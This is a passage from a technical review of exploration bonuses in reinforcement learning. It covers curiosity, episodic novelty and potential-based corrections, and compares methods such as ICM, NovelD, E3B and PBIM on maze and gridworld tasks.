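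ICM covered less of the maze than PPO did with no reward. DMLab's standard actions include firing a weapon, and the ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition because the effects on the screen were hard to predict. This distraction was unintentional. When the researchers removed the firing action, ICM's coverage was still only 87, compared with 217 for PPO alone. They suspect that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

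The area ICM covered rose early in training and then declined. Savinov and colleagues worry that in a real task this peak might pass before the agent first finds the goal.

### A robot that already knows the direction

Zhelo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration for Mapless Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used ICM to train a simulated robot. The robot received 72 laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, but had no map or camera. It could move 6 centimetres forward or turn 8 degrees either way. The floor plans measured about 5 by 4 metres and had long corridors and dead ends.

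The usual way to make A3C explore is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying partly random wherever the robot is. Zhelo and colleagues trained robots on Map 1 with and without this bonus and with and without curiosity, then tested them on 300 episodes in each of four maps. These are the success rates:

| Exploration method | Map 1 (training) | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
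| None | 88.3% | 66.0% | 51.3% | 44.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 96.7% | 85.3% | 69.7% | 34.3% |
| Curiosity | 98.7% | 87.7% | 63.7% | 45.0% |
| Both | 100% | 82.7% | 72.7% | 55.0% |

Adding curiosity to the entropy bonus made a large difference to success only on Map 4, the hardest map, and slightly lowered success on Map 2. It had a clearer effect on route length. On Map 1, the average fell from 102 steps to 75.

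However, in every condition, including the one with no exploration method, the robot also got a shaping reward of 0.15 for each metre it reduced its straight-line distance to the target. The experiment therefore shows what curiosity adds to this shaping reward, rather than whether curiosity can replace it. Straight-line shaping can lead a robot into dead ends, and Zhelo and colleagues think that curiosity helped the robots get out by drawing them towards places they couldn't yet predict.

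### Combining curiosity with distance

*Directed curiosity-driven exploration in hard exploration, sparse reward environments* (Jeewa, Pillay and Jembere, 2019) compared the same combination with each of its parts. The agent was a ball on a platform that had to roll to a target in the opposite corner. Each method had five training runs.

On an empty platform, the distance reward worked well and was faster than curiosity. With a single wall across the direct path, it failed in all five runs, as it did in the U-shaped grid. Curiosity alone succeeded in most runs, and the two rewards combined succeeded in all five. In each of two mazes, the distance reward never produced a good final policy, while curiosity did in two of five runs and the combination in three. Agents with curiosity alone often found the target and then lost it, because they kept exploring and got stuck in dead ends.

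The advantage in each maze is one run, which could easily be chance. In the second maze, the distance reward was at most a millionth per step. The penalty for each step was 10,000 times larger, so the distance reward is unlikely to have guided the agent there.

Jeewa and colleagues state that their distance reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't have the potential-based form. If the agent ends a step at distance D from the target, it gets C(1 − D/Dmax) if it has moved closer and −C × D/Dmax if it hasn't, where C is a small constant and Dmax the largest possible distance. Moving from distance d to d − 1 and back therefore earns

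C × [1 − (2d − 1)/Dmax]

which is positive whenever the agent is in the nearer half of the range. This is the bicycle's loophole again. With the values of C used for the wall and the mazes, the step penalty more than cancels the gain, so it did no harm there.

A fixed weight on curiosity has another drawback, since the agent keeps getting rewards for novelty when it is almost at the target. Sun, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *DynCur-Geo*, reduce the weight as the agent gets closer. Their agent is a simulated drone that searches a 5-by-5 grid of aerial photographs. It gets a picture or a short description of the target, sees only the photograph of its current cell, and has 10 moves. The weight on its prediction-error reward is

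λ = 0.405 + 0.595 × (distance left / distance at the start)

with the fraction capped at 1. A drone that starts 8 cells away has a weight of 1 at first, 0.70 when it is halfway and 0.41 at the target. The drone also gets a reward for progress and a potential-based shaping reward, both calculated from the distance to the target.

The table compares this system with the one it builds on, *GeoExplorer* (2025), which gives curiosity a fixed weight. The targets here are aerial pictures.

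| Distance to the target at the start | GeoExplorer | DynCur-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 68.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 84.3% |
| 8 | 67.7% | 92.3% |

The drone finds distant targets more easily than near ones, possibly because of the grid's shape. Two cells that are 8 moves apart on a 5-by-5 grid must be opposite corners, so a drone that just crosses the grid will find the target without recognising anything. At distance 4, where there are many more places to look, the new system did worse than the old one. The gains may therefore come partly from a tendency to fly to the far side.

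Sun and colleagues also varied the weight while keeping the other rewards. The drone succeeded in 63% of searches when the weight depended on distance and in 59% when it stayed at 0.405, averaged over all distances and three kinds of target description. With curiosity as the only reward, its success rate fell to 15% at distance 4 and 5% at distance 8.

The drone isn't given the target's location during a search, but the training program uses it to calculate the progress reward, the shaping reward and the weight on curiosity. The hybrids of Zhelo and Jeewa and their colleagues need the location too, and also give it to the agent. A shortest-path reward usually requires more than the target's location, but on Sun and colleagues' open grid the location also gives the shortest route. Sun and colleagues didn't test the drone with curiosity and a reward only at the target, which would have shown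 how well it could learn without that information.

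## Mazes that change every episode: novelty within an episode

In Montezuma's Revenge and the VizDoom maze, the layout stayed the same, so what an agent learned about a place in one episode still held in the next. MiniGrid tasks remove this advantage by generating a new layout at the start of every episode. In MultiRoom, the agent has to open a series of doors to reach a goal in the last room. In KeyCorridor, it also has to find the key to a locked door. ObstructedMaze is the hardest group, because boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors. The agent again sees only a small patch of the grid and gets a reward only if it succeeds.

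Neither a fixed potential nor a count of visits to each cell stays useful when the maze changes. The cell (5, 3) may be next to the goal in one maze and inside a wall in another. Distance-based shaping therefore requires computing new distances for each layout, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's program did. With visit counts, an agent that has stood on (5, 3) in a thousand earlier mazes gets almost no bonus for reaching it in a new maze.

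Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of bonus. A global bonus compares a state with everything the agent has experienced in training, while an episodic bonus compares it only with the current episode. With N(s) for all visits to state s and Nₑ(s) for visits in this episode, simple versions are:

- global: 1/√N(s)
- episodic: 1 if Nₑ(s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Pseudo-counts, random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) give global bonuses, while Savinov and colleagues' reachability bonus is episodic because its memory is empty at the start of each episode.

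Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) measured how much a changing layout matters by training agents in a ten-room MultiRoom maze with no task reward. When the maze was always the same, agents with a count-based bonus or RND got as far as the ninth room, and agents with ICM reached the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, agents with the count-based bonus reached only the fourth room, those with RND the third, and those with ICM the second. Agents with RIDE, the bonus the researchers proposed, reached all ten rooms in both cases.

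### Rewarding change and rewarding new territory

RIDE rewards the agent for actions that change its surroundings. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √Nₑ(s′)

where φ(s) is a list of features learned in the same way as ICM's. ICM rewards errors in predicting these features, whereas RIDE rewards the size of the change. Dividing by √Nₑ(s′) discourages the agent from going back and forth between two states with very different features.

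In one MultiRoom task, the RIDE bonus averaged 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. RND and ICM gave roughly the same bonus for all three. Opening doors usually brings the agent closer to the goal in these mazes, so RIDE guides the agent toward it without a map. RIDE would help less in a maze where the biggest changes had nothing to do with the route.

Because the count restarts every episode, RIDE's bonus doesn't fade as training goes on. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this an advantage, since the agent still has a reason to explore after 100 million frames. In *NovelD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that an agent still gets a bonus for opening doors after it has learned the task, so the policy with the highest total reward may not be the best one for the task.

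Their own bonus is

max[ n(s′) − α n(s), 0 ] if Nₑ(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here n(s) is the RND error, a global measure of novelty, and α is a constant, for which 0.5 worked best. The agent gets a reward when it moves from a familiar state to a less familiar one, but only on its first visit to that state in the episode. With α = 1, the first part of the formula has the same form as the bicycle's one-sided bonus, but uses novelty instead of closeness to the goal. The first-visit rule closes the same loophole by preventing the agent from collecting the reward again when it returns to a state.

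NovelD's global part is less misleading than a count of positions because the RND networks take the agent's view as input, so a view of a closed door is familiar wherever the door is.

### A walk through two rooms

Suppose a closed door separates room A, with cells A1 and A2, from room B, with cells B1 and B2. The agent starts at A1, opens the door and enters room B. It then goes back to the doorway once before continuing to B2. For simplicity, it can step either way without turning.

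The example assumes that RIDE's features change by 0.05 when the door opens and by 0.02 with each step, which is close to the measured averages. For NovelD, it uses the count-based form from *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work. Novelty is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has had this view across all mazes, and α is 1. The starting view has N = 1,000, and each view's N stays fixed during the walk.

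| Move | N for the new view | Visits this episode | RIDE | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 500 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Open the door | 20 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Into the doorway | 10 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| On to B1 | 2 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| Back to the doorway | 10 | 2 | 0.014 | 0 |
| To B1 again | 2 | 2 | 0.014 | 0 |
| On to B2 | 2 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 |

RIDE rewards the agent for every move, and most for opening the door. NovelD gives 80% of the total reward for entering room B and nothing for B2, whose view is no rarer than B1's.

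The NovelD rewards add up to 1/2 − 1/1,000 = 0.499, and the total would be the same if room A were much longer. An ordinary count-based bonus gives a small reward in every cell, so a long corridor yields more total reward than a short one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells, after removing the cut-off at zero from their bonus. With a count-based bonus, the agent made about 66,000 visits to the longest corridor and 8,000 to one of the short ones. With NovelD, it made between 25,000 and 29,000 visits to each corridor.

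NovelD agents solved all 12 of the hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps. In the same comparison, RIDE agents solved six and RND agents two.

### When no observation repeats

In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that RIDE and NovelD did not learn the MiniGrid tasks without the episodic count. Earlier papers had presented this count as a minor addition.

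But such a count works only if the agent sees exactly the same thing twice. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, each observation includes a step counter, so every observation is new and Nₑ is always 1. Standard NovelD performed poorly there. Counting only the agent's position fixed this on nine navigation tasks but failed on seven tasks that required skills such as using objects. Counting the game's text messages instead worked well on the skill tasks but poorly on navigation.

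Henaff and colleagues' bonus, E3B, doesn't require exact repeats. It measures how far the current features φ lie from those seen earlier in the episode:

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, where C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the earlier states in the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. If every state has its own feature, the bonus after n earlier visits is 1/(n + λ), which is close to an inverse count.

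When states share features, visiting one also reduces the bonus for similar states. Suppose there are two features, λ = 0.1, and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) three times. C then has 3.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Seeing (1, 0) again earns 1/3.1 = 0.32, while seeing (0, 1), which has no overlap with it, earns 1/0.1 = 10. Seeing (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with (1, 0), earns 0.64/3.1 + 0.36/0.1 = 3.8.

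E3B learns its features by predicting the agent's actions, like ICM's inverse model. It had the best overall results on the 16 MiniHack tasks, and nobody had to choose between positions and messages. The researchers also trained agents without a task reward in Habitat's scanned buildings. In buildings they had never visited, E3B agents saw considerably more of the floor plan than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD.

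Learned features can still misjudge how far apart two places are. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, therefore base their bonus, ETD, on travel time. Let p(y | x) be the probability that an agent starting in x is in y after a random number of steps, where k steps have probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. The distance is

d(x, y) = log[ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ].

If the agent always takes m steps to get from x to y, then p(y | x) = γᵐ p(y | y), so the distance is m × log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps. The bonus is the smallest distance from any earlier state in the episode to the current state.

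The distance d depends on what the agent usually does. If it measured the shortest possible route instead, every new state would earn the same bonus, because the earlier states include the one the agent has just left. Suppose an agent at a closed door opens it with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays put. With γ = 0.99, the distance to the open-door state is 0.096, compared with 0.010 for a move the agent always makes. The agent therefore earns a larger bonus for transitions it rarely makes, even when they take only one action.

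A neural network learns these distances by learning to distinguish real pairs of states from mismatched ones. A real pair is a state and a later state from the same episode. In a spiral maze, the network's estimates closely followed the true distances after 100 random episodes. The features that E3B uses gave uneven estimates, and Savinov and colleagues' near-or-far score couldn't distinguish between most of the more distant places.

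On eight hard MiniGrid tasks, ETD agents learned faster than agents using any other bonus tested. On the full ObstructedMaze, they came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as NovelD agents needed. RND barely helped. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to every observation, NovelD failed completely, E3B still worked reasonably well, and ETD did best.

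They also kept the ETD bonus but replaced its distance measure with distances between learned features. This made little difference on a task with one key and one door, but slowed learning on a version of ObstructedMaze. An accurate distance therefore seems to matter more when the maze has more things to interact with.

### When to reset the count

An episodic bonus gives the agent no reason to try something different in the next episode. Suppose there are M corridors, each long enough to take up a whole episode, and only one leads to the goal. Walking down any of them earns the full episodic bonus, so the agent has a 1/M chance of settling on the right one. With a global bonus, each corridor becomes less rewarding with use, so the agent eventually tries the others.

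Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two simple bonuses on MiniHack tasks. The MultiRoom version has lava walls that end the episode on contact. The researchers varied the number of layouts and whether the bonus counted positions or text messages. They also tried multiplying the two bonuses together. The table shows average rewards over five runs, with 1 close to the maximum:

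| Task | What the bonus counts | Number of layouts | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | Positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
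| KeyRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Ten layouts were enough to make the global count of positions useless. But a global count of messages worked even when no layout repeated, so mazes that change every episode don't always require an episodic bonus.

Henaff and colleagues explain this by how much the value of a counted feature varies between layouts. The best return from cell (5, 3) depends on where the goal is, whereas the message "The door opens!" means progress in every maze. A global bonus leads the agent to one feature after another and runs out along the way. If the same features are valuable in every maze, the agent finds them and the task reward then keeps it returning to them. If their value varies, the bonus for a cell may be gone before the agent meets a maze where that cell matters.

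Counting messages also brings back some of the circularity, because the designer has to know that the messages mark progress along the route, even without knowing the route itself.

Multiplying the two bonuses never did much worse than using the better one alone. Adding them works less well, probably because the global bonus shrinks during training while the episodic bonus resets every episode and soon dominates the sum. On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B by RND clearly improved on E3B alone, but adding RND to E3B gave no meaningful improvement.

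The product isn't always the best choice, however. In Habitat, where the building can change from one episode to the next, E3B did well, RND did poorly, and the product fell short of E3B. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND did well and E3B did poorly, while the product nearly matched RND.

### Remembering what exploration reveals

When the maze is new every episode, the agent also has to remember what it has found during the episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) combined E3B and NovelD with five kinds of neural network that have memory and one that doesn't.

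In their MysteryPath task, the agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The researchers kept the task and changed only the reward. These are the success rates, averaged over ten runs, for an LSTM, a long-established memory network, and for GatedDeltaNet, a newer design:

| Task reward | LSTM, no bonus | LSTM, E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, E3B | GatedDeltaNet, NovelD |
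|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 14% | 17% | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| Goal, with a penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Goal, plus a reward for progress along the path | 26% | 18% | 67% | 65% | 82% |
| Goal, plus a reward for re-entering known cells | 6% | 18% | 2% | 62% | 57% |

With the goal reward alone, E3B greatly helped GatedDeltaNet but barely helped the LSTM. Exploring reveals the path, but the agent benefits only if it still remembers the path after returning to the start. For an agent without any memory, E3B lowered the success rate from 6% to zero.

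The reward for progress along the path is a shaping reward that contains the solution. It raised GatedDeltaNet's success to 67%, barely more than the 63% with E3B, which requires no knowledge of the path. The gap was larger for RetNet, another newer network, which reached 75% with the progress reward and 56% with E3B. Adding E3B to the progress reward made four of the five memory networks worse, probably because its continual novelty rewards interfered with the better guidance from the progress reward. NovelD, which gives rewards on fewer steps, interfered less and helped GatedDeltaNet.

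The penalty was only 1/128 per step off the path, and the best policy never incurs it. But without a bonus, the agents learned to stay on familiar safe cells until time ran out. The step penalty that Koenig and Simmons studied had the opposite effect because it applied to every move, so staying in familiar places didn't avoid it. Both bonuses got the agents moving again, even though NovelD's rewards averaged only 0.3 times the penalty.

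The LSTM could benefit from a bonus when there was less to remember. In another task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and use it to choose the correct branch at a distant junction. With a 3×3 view, the LSTM agents succeeded half the time without a bonus, no better than guessing, and 98% of the time with E3B. In a third task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence and couldn't affect what it saw, neither bonus made much difference.

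Malegaonkar and colleagues used a bonus weight of 0.03 throughout. They tested only PPO and only bonuses with an episodic part, so the results may differ for purely global bonuses or other learning algorithms.

### Letting the program choose the weight

The weight of the bonus also involves a guess about the task. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to set the weight separately for each state. The agent's reward is

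r + α β(s) I

where r is the task reward, I is an ICM curiosity bonus, and α is a fixed constant. The network chooses β(s) between 0.1 and 2. Its training increases the correlation between the weighted bonus β(s)I and the discounted task return that follows, and discourages values far from 1.

This strengthens curiosity in states from which the agent has gone on to succeed. But a correlation doesn't show that exploring there caused the success. The discounted return is highest just before the goal, so the method may favour bonuses earned close to it, whether or not they helped.

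Nguyen and Nguyen compared this adaptive weight with five fixed weights on five MiniGrid tasks. On the four that involved doors, keys or objects, the adaptive weight usually led to faster and more consistent learning, without separate tuning for each task. In two of these tasks, the researchers tracked the adaptive weights and found that most had fallen close to the minimum by the end of training, when the agent no longer needed to explore.

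The adaptive weight had no clear advantage in the fifth task, a large empty room. Like the learned rewards that Devidze and colleagues examined, it has nothing to learn from until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, β stays near its starting value, so the designer's initial choice still determines how strongly the agent explores.

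## Whether exploration bonuses can be trusted: potentials over experience and the alarm machine

Lowering the weight of an exploration bonus makes it less of a distraction, but it also weakens exploration and generally doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An agent may keep collecting the bonus at the expense of the task, or earn a large bonus while learning little that is useful about its surroundings.

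### When stalling becomes the best policy

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) calculated when an exploration bonus makes it worthwhile for an agent to delay reaching the goal. Their agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in MiniGrid. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of α/n on its n-th visit to a state within the episode. A state is the agent's position and whether it has the key, so turning on the spot counts as another visit.

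Suppose the agent is about to collect the goal reward and has visited its current cell n times. Turning on the spot for t steps first is worthwhile if

1 − γᵗ < α [ 1/(n + 1) + γ/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n + t) ].

The left side is the reward lost to the delay, and the right side is the bonus for turning. With γ = 0.995, the first wasted step loses 0.005. With α = 0.025 and n = 1, it earns 0.0125. The second turn earns 0.0083 and the third 0.0063, before discounting. The fourth earns 0.005, which only offsets the loss, so the agent does best to waste three steps. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the first turn earns 0.0025 and loses 0.01, so the agent should go straight to the goal.

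More training doesn't remove this incentive, because the count restarts every episode. A bonus based on all visits so far fades, but Bahrpeyma points out that count-based bonuses, prediction-error curiosity and random network distillation (RND) all lack the potential-based form. Any of them can make the agent favour novelty over finishing the task.

### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues' remedy, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode, then subtracts those bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting. For example, if the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step episode with γ = 0.9, PBIM subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79 on the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses total 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and the deduction is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, so they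 cancel.

To see the link with potentials, let F(t) be the bonus at step t and U(t) the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t onwards. Then U(t) = F(t) + γU(t + 1), which rearranges to

F(t) = γ[−U(t + 1)] − [−U(t)].

Any bonus therefore has the potential-based form, with −U as the potential. That form alone doesn't guarantee that the best action stays the same, because U depends on what the agent does next. The deduction restores the guarantee by changing the potential at the end of the episode, the same term that caused the problem in Grześ's example. From any step onwards, the remaining bonuses and the deduction add up to an amount that depends only on bonuses the agent has already received. The agent's next action can't change that amount, so the best action stays the same.

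The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Count-based bonuses, RND and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) meet this condition, but empowerment does not. Empowerment rewards an agent for being where its actions have the most influence on what it observes next.

In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.995, the deduction for a bonus from the first step is about 25 times the bonus. An agent that hasn't yet learned how the rewards cancel may conclude that the places it reaches late in an episode, usually including the goal, are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that both the bonuses and the final correction average zero.

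The table shows how many steps the agent needed to learn the key-and-door task and, after the semicolon, the average length of its episodes afterwards:

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Never learned | Never learned |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Never learned | Never learned |
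| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

Where the agent could gain by stalling, the normalised version learned faster than the ordinary bonus and found shorter routes. In the first column, where stalling rarely helped, it was slightly slower. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before the bonus has helped it explore. They report the spread across 16 parallel processes, not separate training runs, so the results don't show how often training would succeed if repeated.

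They also tested an RND bonus on Cliff Walking, a small grid where the shortest route runs along a cliff edge, and chose settings to keep the bonus from fading. Agents with the ordinary bonus or plain PBIM never reached the goal, even though PBIM provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those without a bonus. On a grid 50 cells long, they did better, but no method produced a stable route within 10,000 episodes.

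Later work extended the method. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduces generalised reward matching (GRM), a family of corrections that includes PBIM, and proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) remains practical in long episodes such as those in Montezuma's Revenge.

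### Learning as a decision problem

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that if a bonus measures what the agent has learned, the program shouldn't cancel it at the end of each episode, because the knowledge is still useful in the next one.

Their alternative treats learning itself as a decision problem. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state combines the agent's current situation with its history of states, actions and rewards. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as its history grows. A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger problem, since it chooses an action for each history. The best algorithm has the highest expected return, counting any reward it gives up while exploring.

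In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per meal. A nearby bush gives 150 per meal with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, the expected returns are:

- 420 for eating the weed forever
- 280 for moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens
- 600 for trying the bush and coming back if it has no food.

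An algorithm that compares only the first two plans stays on the weed and never learns about the bush. Lidayan and colleagues argue that Q-learning and policy-gradient methods behave similarly, because they choose actions as if they would learn nothing more. A curiosity reward can make up for the value of future learning, which these methods leave out.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

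Let V(s, h) be the best expected return from state s with history h, and let h₀ be the history at the very start, before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues split the value into two parts:

V(s, h) = [ V(s, h) − V(s, h₀) ] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience has changed the return it can expect from s. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is the return the agent can expect from s before it has learned anything.

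For an inexperienced caterpillar, the value of opportunity is 600 on the weed and 637 on the bush. If the caterpillar on the weed could find out in advance whether the bush had food, its expected return would rise from 600 to about 662, so the information is worth about 62.

Goal-distance shaping and curiosity reward different kinds of progress. An agent that walks towards a goal it can already see learns nothing, but it reaches a more valuable place, so a distance reward signals opportunity. An agent that explores a new part of a maze and finds it empty may be no better placed than before, but it has less left to search. Count-based bonuses and prediction errors are meant to signal this value of information.

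The split also explains why bonuses mislead agents. Pictures on a noisy television have no value of information because they can't help the agent raise its return. If the television never showed the same picture twice, even RND would mislead the agent.

### Potentials over the agent's history

Since the history is part of the state, a potential can depend on it. For a move that extends the history from h to h′, the shaping reward is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

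One simple potential is the number of distinct states the agent has visited since training began. If the agent has visited 40 states and γ = 0.99, entering a new state earns 0.99 × 41 − 40 = 0.59 and returning to a visited one earns −0.40. Once it has visited all 50 states of a small maze, every move earns −0.50, so the bonus no longer favours any move.

Lidayan and colleagues prove two theorems about such rewards. The first concerns meta-learning, in which one program trains another program's learning algorithm on many tasks. An added reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this potential-based form. The argument is the same as for ordinary shaping.

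They tested this on a choice between two levers, one paying off 10% of the time and the other 90%, with ten pulls per task. The potential was the number of times the algorithm had pulled whichever lever paid off first. Using this potential sped up meta-learning, and the program still learned the best algorithm. When they used the same number directly as a reward, the program learned an algorithm that kept pulling the lever that paid off first, even when it was the worse one.

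In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent looks for one good policy in one environment, the form of the bonus alone isn't enough. The history at the end of an episode depends on what the agent did, so the agent can still gain by raising the potential. The second theorem therefore also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall during training. Such a potential eventually levels off. After that, a policy that the agent settles on can gain almost nothing by raising the potential further, so if the policy has the highest shaped return, it is also nearly optimal for the task.

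The number of distinct states visited meets both conditions in any finite maze. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the levelling-off takes, or whether the agent will find the policy with the highest shaped return. The proof also relies on all episodes having the same length. If one ends early, the program has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps.

### Mountain Car and the noisy television

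The researchers tested the second theorem on Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step and at most 200 steps per episode. They trained ten PPO agents with each of three extra rewards, all based on the car's horizontal distance from the lowest point of the valley:

- With the current distance as a reward, the car got farther up the slopes early in training but then learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it would have ended the rewards.
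- With the current distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy was safe again, but the car learned no faster. This may be because it lost the reward whenever it rolled back.
- With the greatest distance so far in training as the potential, slightly smoothed, the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

The car's greatest distance so far from the bottom of the valley never decreases, so rolling back doesn't cancel the gain, and the car can't earn the same gain twice. Luo and Cai's reward for getting closer to the goal than before in the episode works similarly, but it needs a map. For Mountain Car, the designer only has to know that getting far from the bottom of the valley is useful, though this is still a hint about the solution.

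Prediction errors don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they rise when the agent watches the television and fall when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace the error with two potentials. The first is the error that a fixed model makes in each state, as in RND. The second depends on the agent's history and is the best accuracy that its own model has reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching television can't keep raising the second potential, and the agent can't gain by staying in a state where the first is high.

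The test environment was a row of eight states with the task reward at the far end. In the second and third states, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between the two. When an ordinary curiosity bonus had a large enough weight, the agent watched TV and ignored the task reward. With the two potentials, it found the reward sooner than with no bonus and kept collecting it.

However, the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand, at 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. The potential based on these errors rises on the way to the task reward, so it partly signals how close the agent is to that reward. The potential based on accuracy also helped when used alone, which is better evidence for the method.

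### Bonuses and behaviour after limited training

The theorems describe optimal policies, which an agent may never reach. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025) examined what agents do after limited training. The researchers used five MiniGrid maps and three bonuses: a count-based one, ICM, and an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random. For each bonus on each map, they trained ten agents with the original bonus and ten more with its GRM-corrected version. Most of the maps were easy enough to learn without a bonus, which provided normal behaviour for comparison.

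They measured how differently two groups of agents spread their time over the cells of the grid. The scale runs from 0 for identical to 2 for no overlap. The table compares each group with the agents that had no bonus, and leaves out the hardest map, which most agents failed to learn:

| Map | Counts | Counts, corrected | Entropy | Entropy, corrected | ICM | ICM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
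| DoorKey, 8×8 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The correction brought the agents closer to normal behaviour in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the agents without a bonus often hadn't found the best policy. On two of the maps, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, so behaving differently from them could be an improvement. The researchers also don't report how much two groups without a bonus would differ by chance.

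The effect on task rewards was just as mixed. On the small DoorKey map, all three bonuses helped agents reach the maximum reward earlier, and the correction delayed this. On the four-room map, where the start and the goal change every episode, every bonus except the corrected entropy bonus lowered the average reward, apparently by distracting the agents. On the 16×16 DoorKey map, only count-based bonuses worked. They succeeded in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it. On the map with red and blue doors, the correction reduced the number of successful count-based runs from ten to seven.

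Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of optimality may not be enough when training time is short, and that the side effects of bonuses may be less harmful than earlier papers suggest.

### The alarm machine

A bonus could leave the final policy intact and still be a poor guide to exploring. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines this with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action sets the machine's mode permanently:

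- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off.
- Play keeps the display on. It shows a digit that the agent controls with two buttons and a colour that changes at random. The agent knows the rule behind both, so the display has nothing to teach it.

In both modes, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

The paper compares the two modes by whether an agent could use its record from one to imitate the record it would have had in the other. An agent that inspected can do this perfectly by copying the alarm signals and generating the display from the known rule. An agent that chose play can't supply the inspection result, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent has to guess, and in at least one possible world it will be wrong at least half the time. Inspection is therefore strictly better for exploring.

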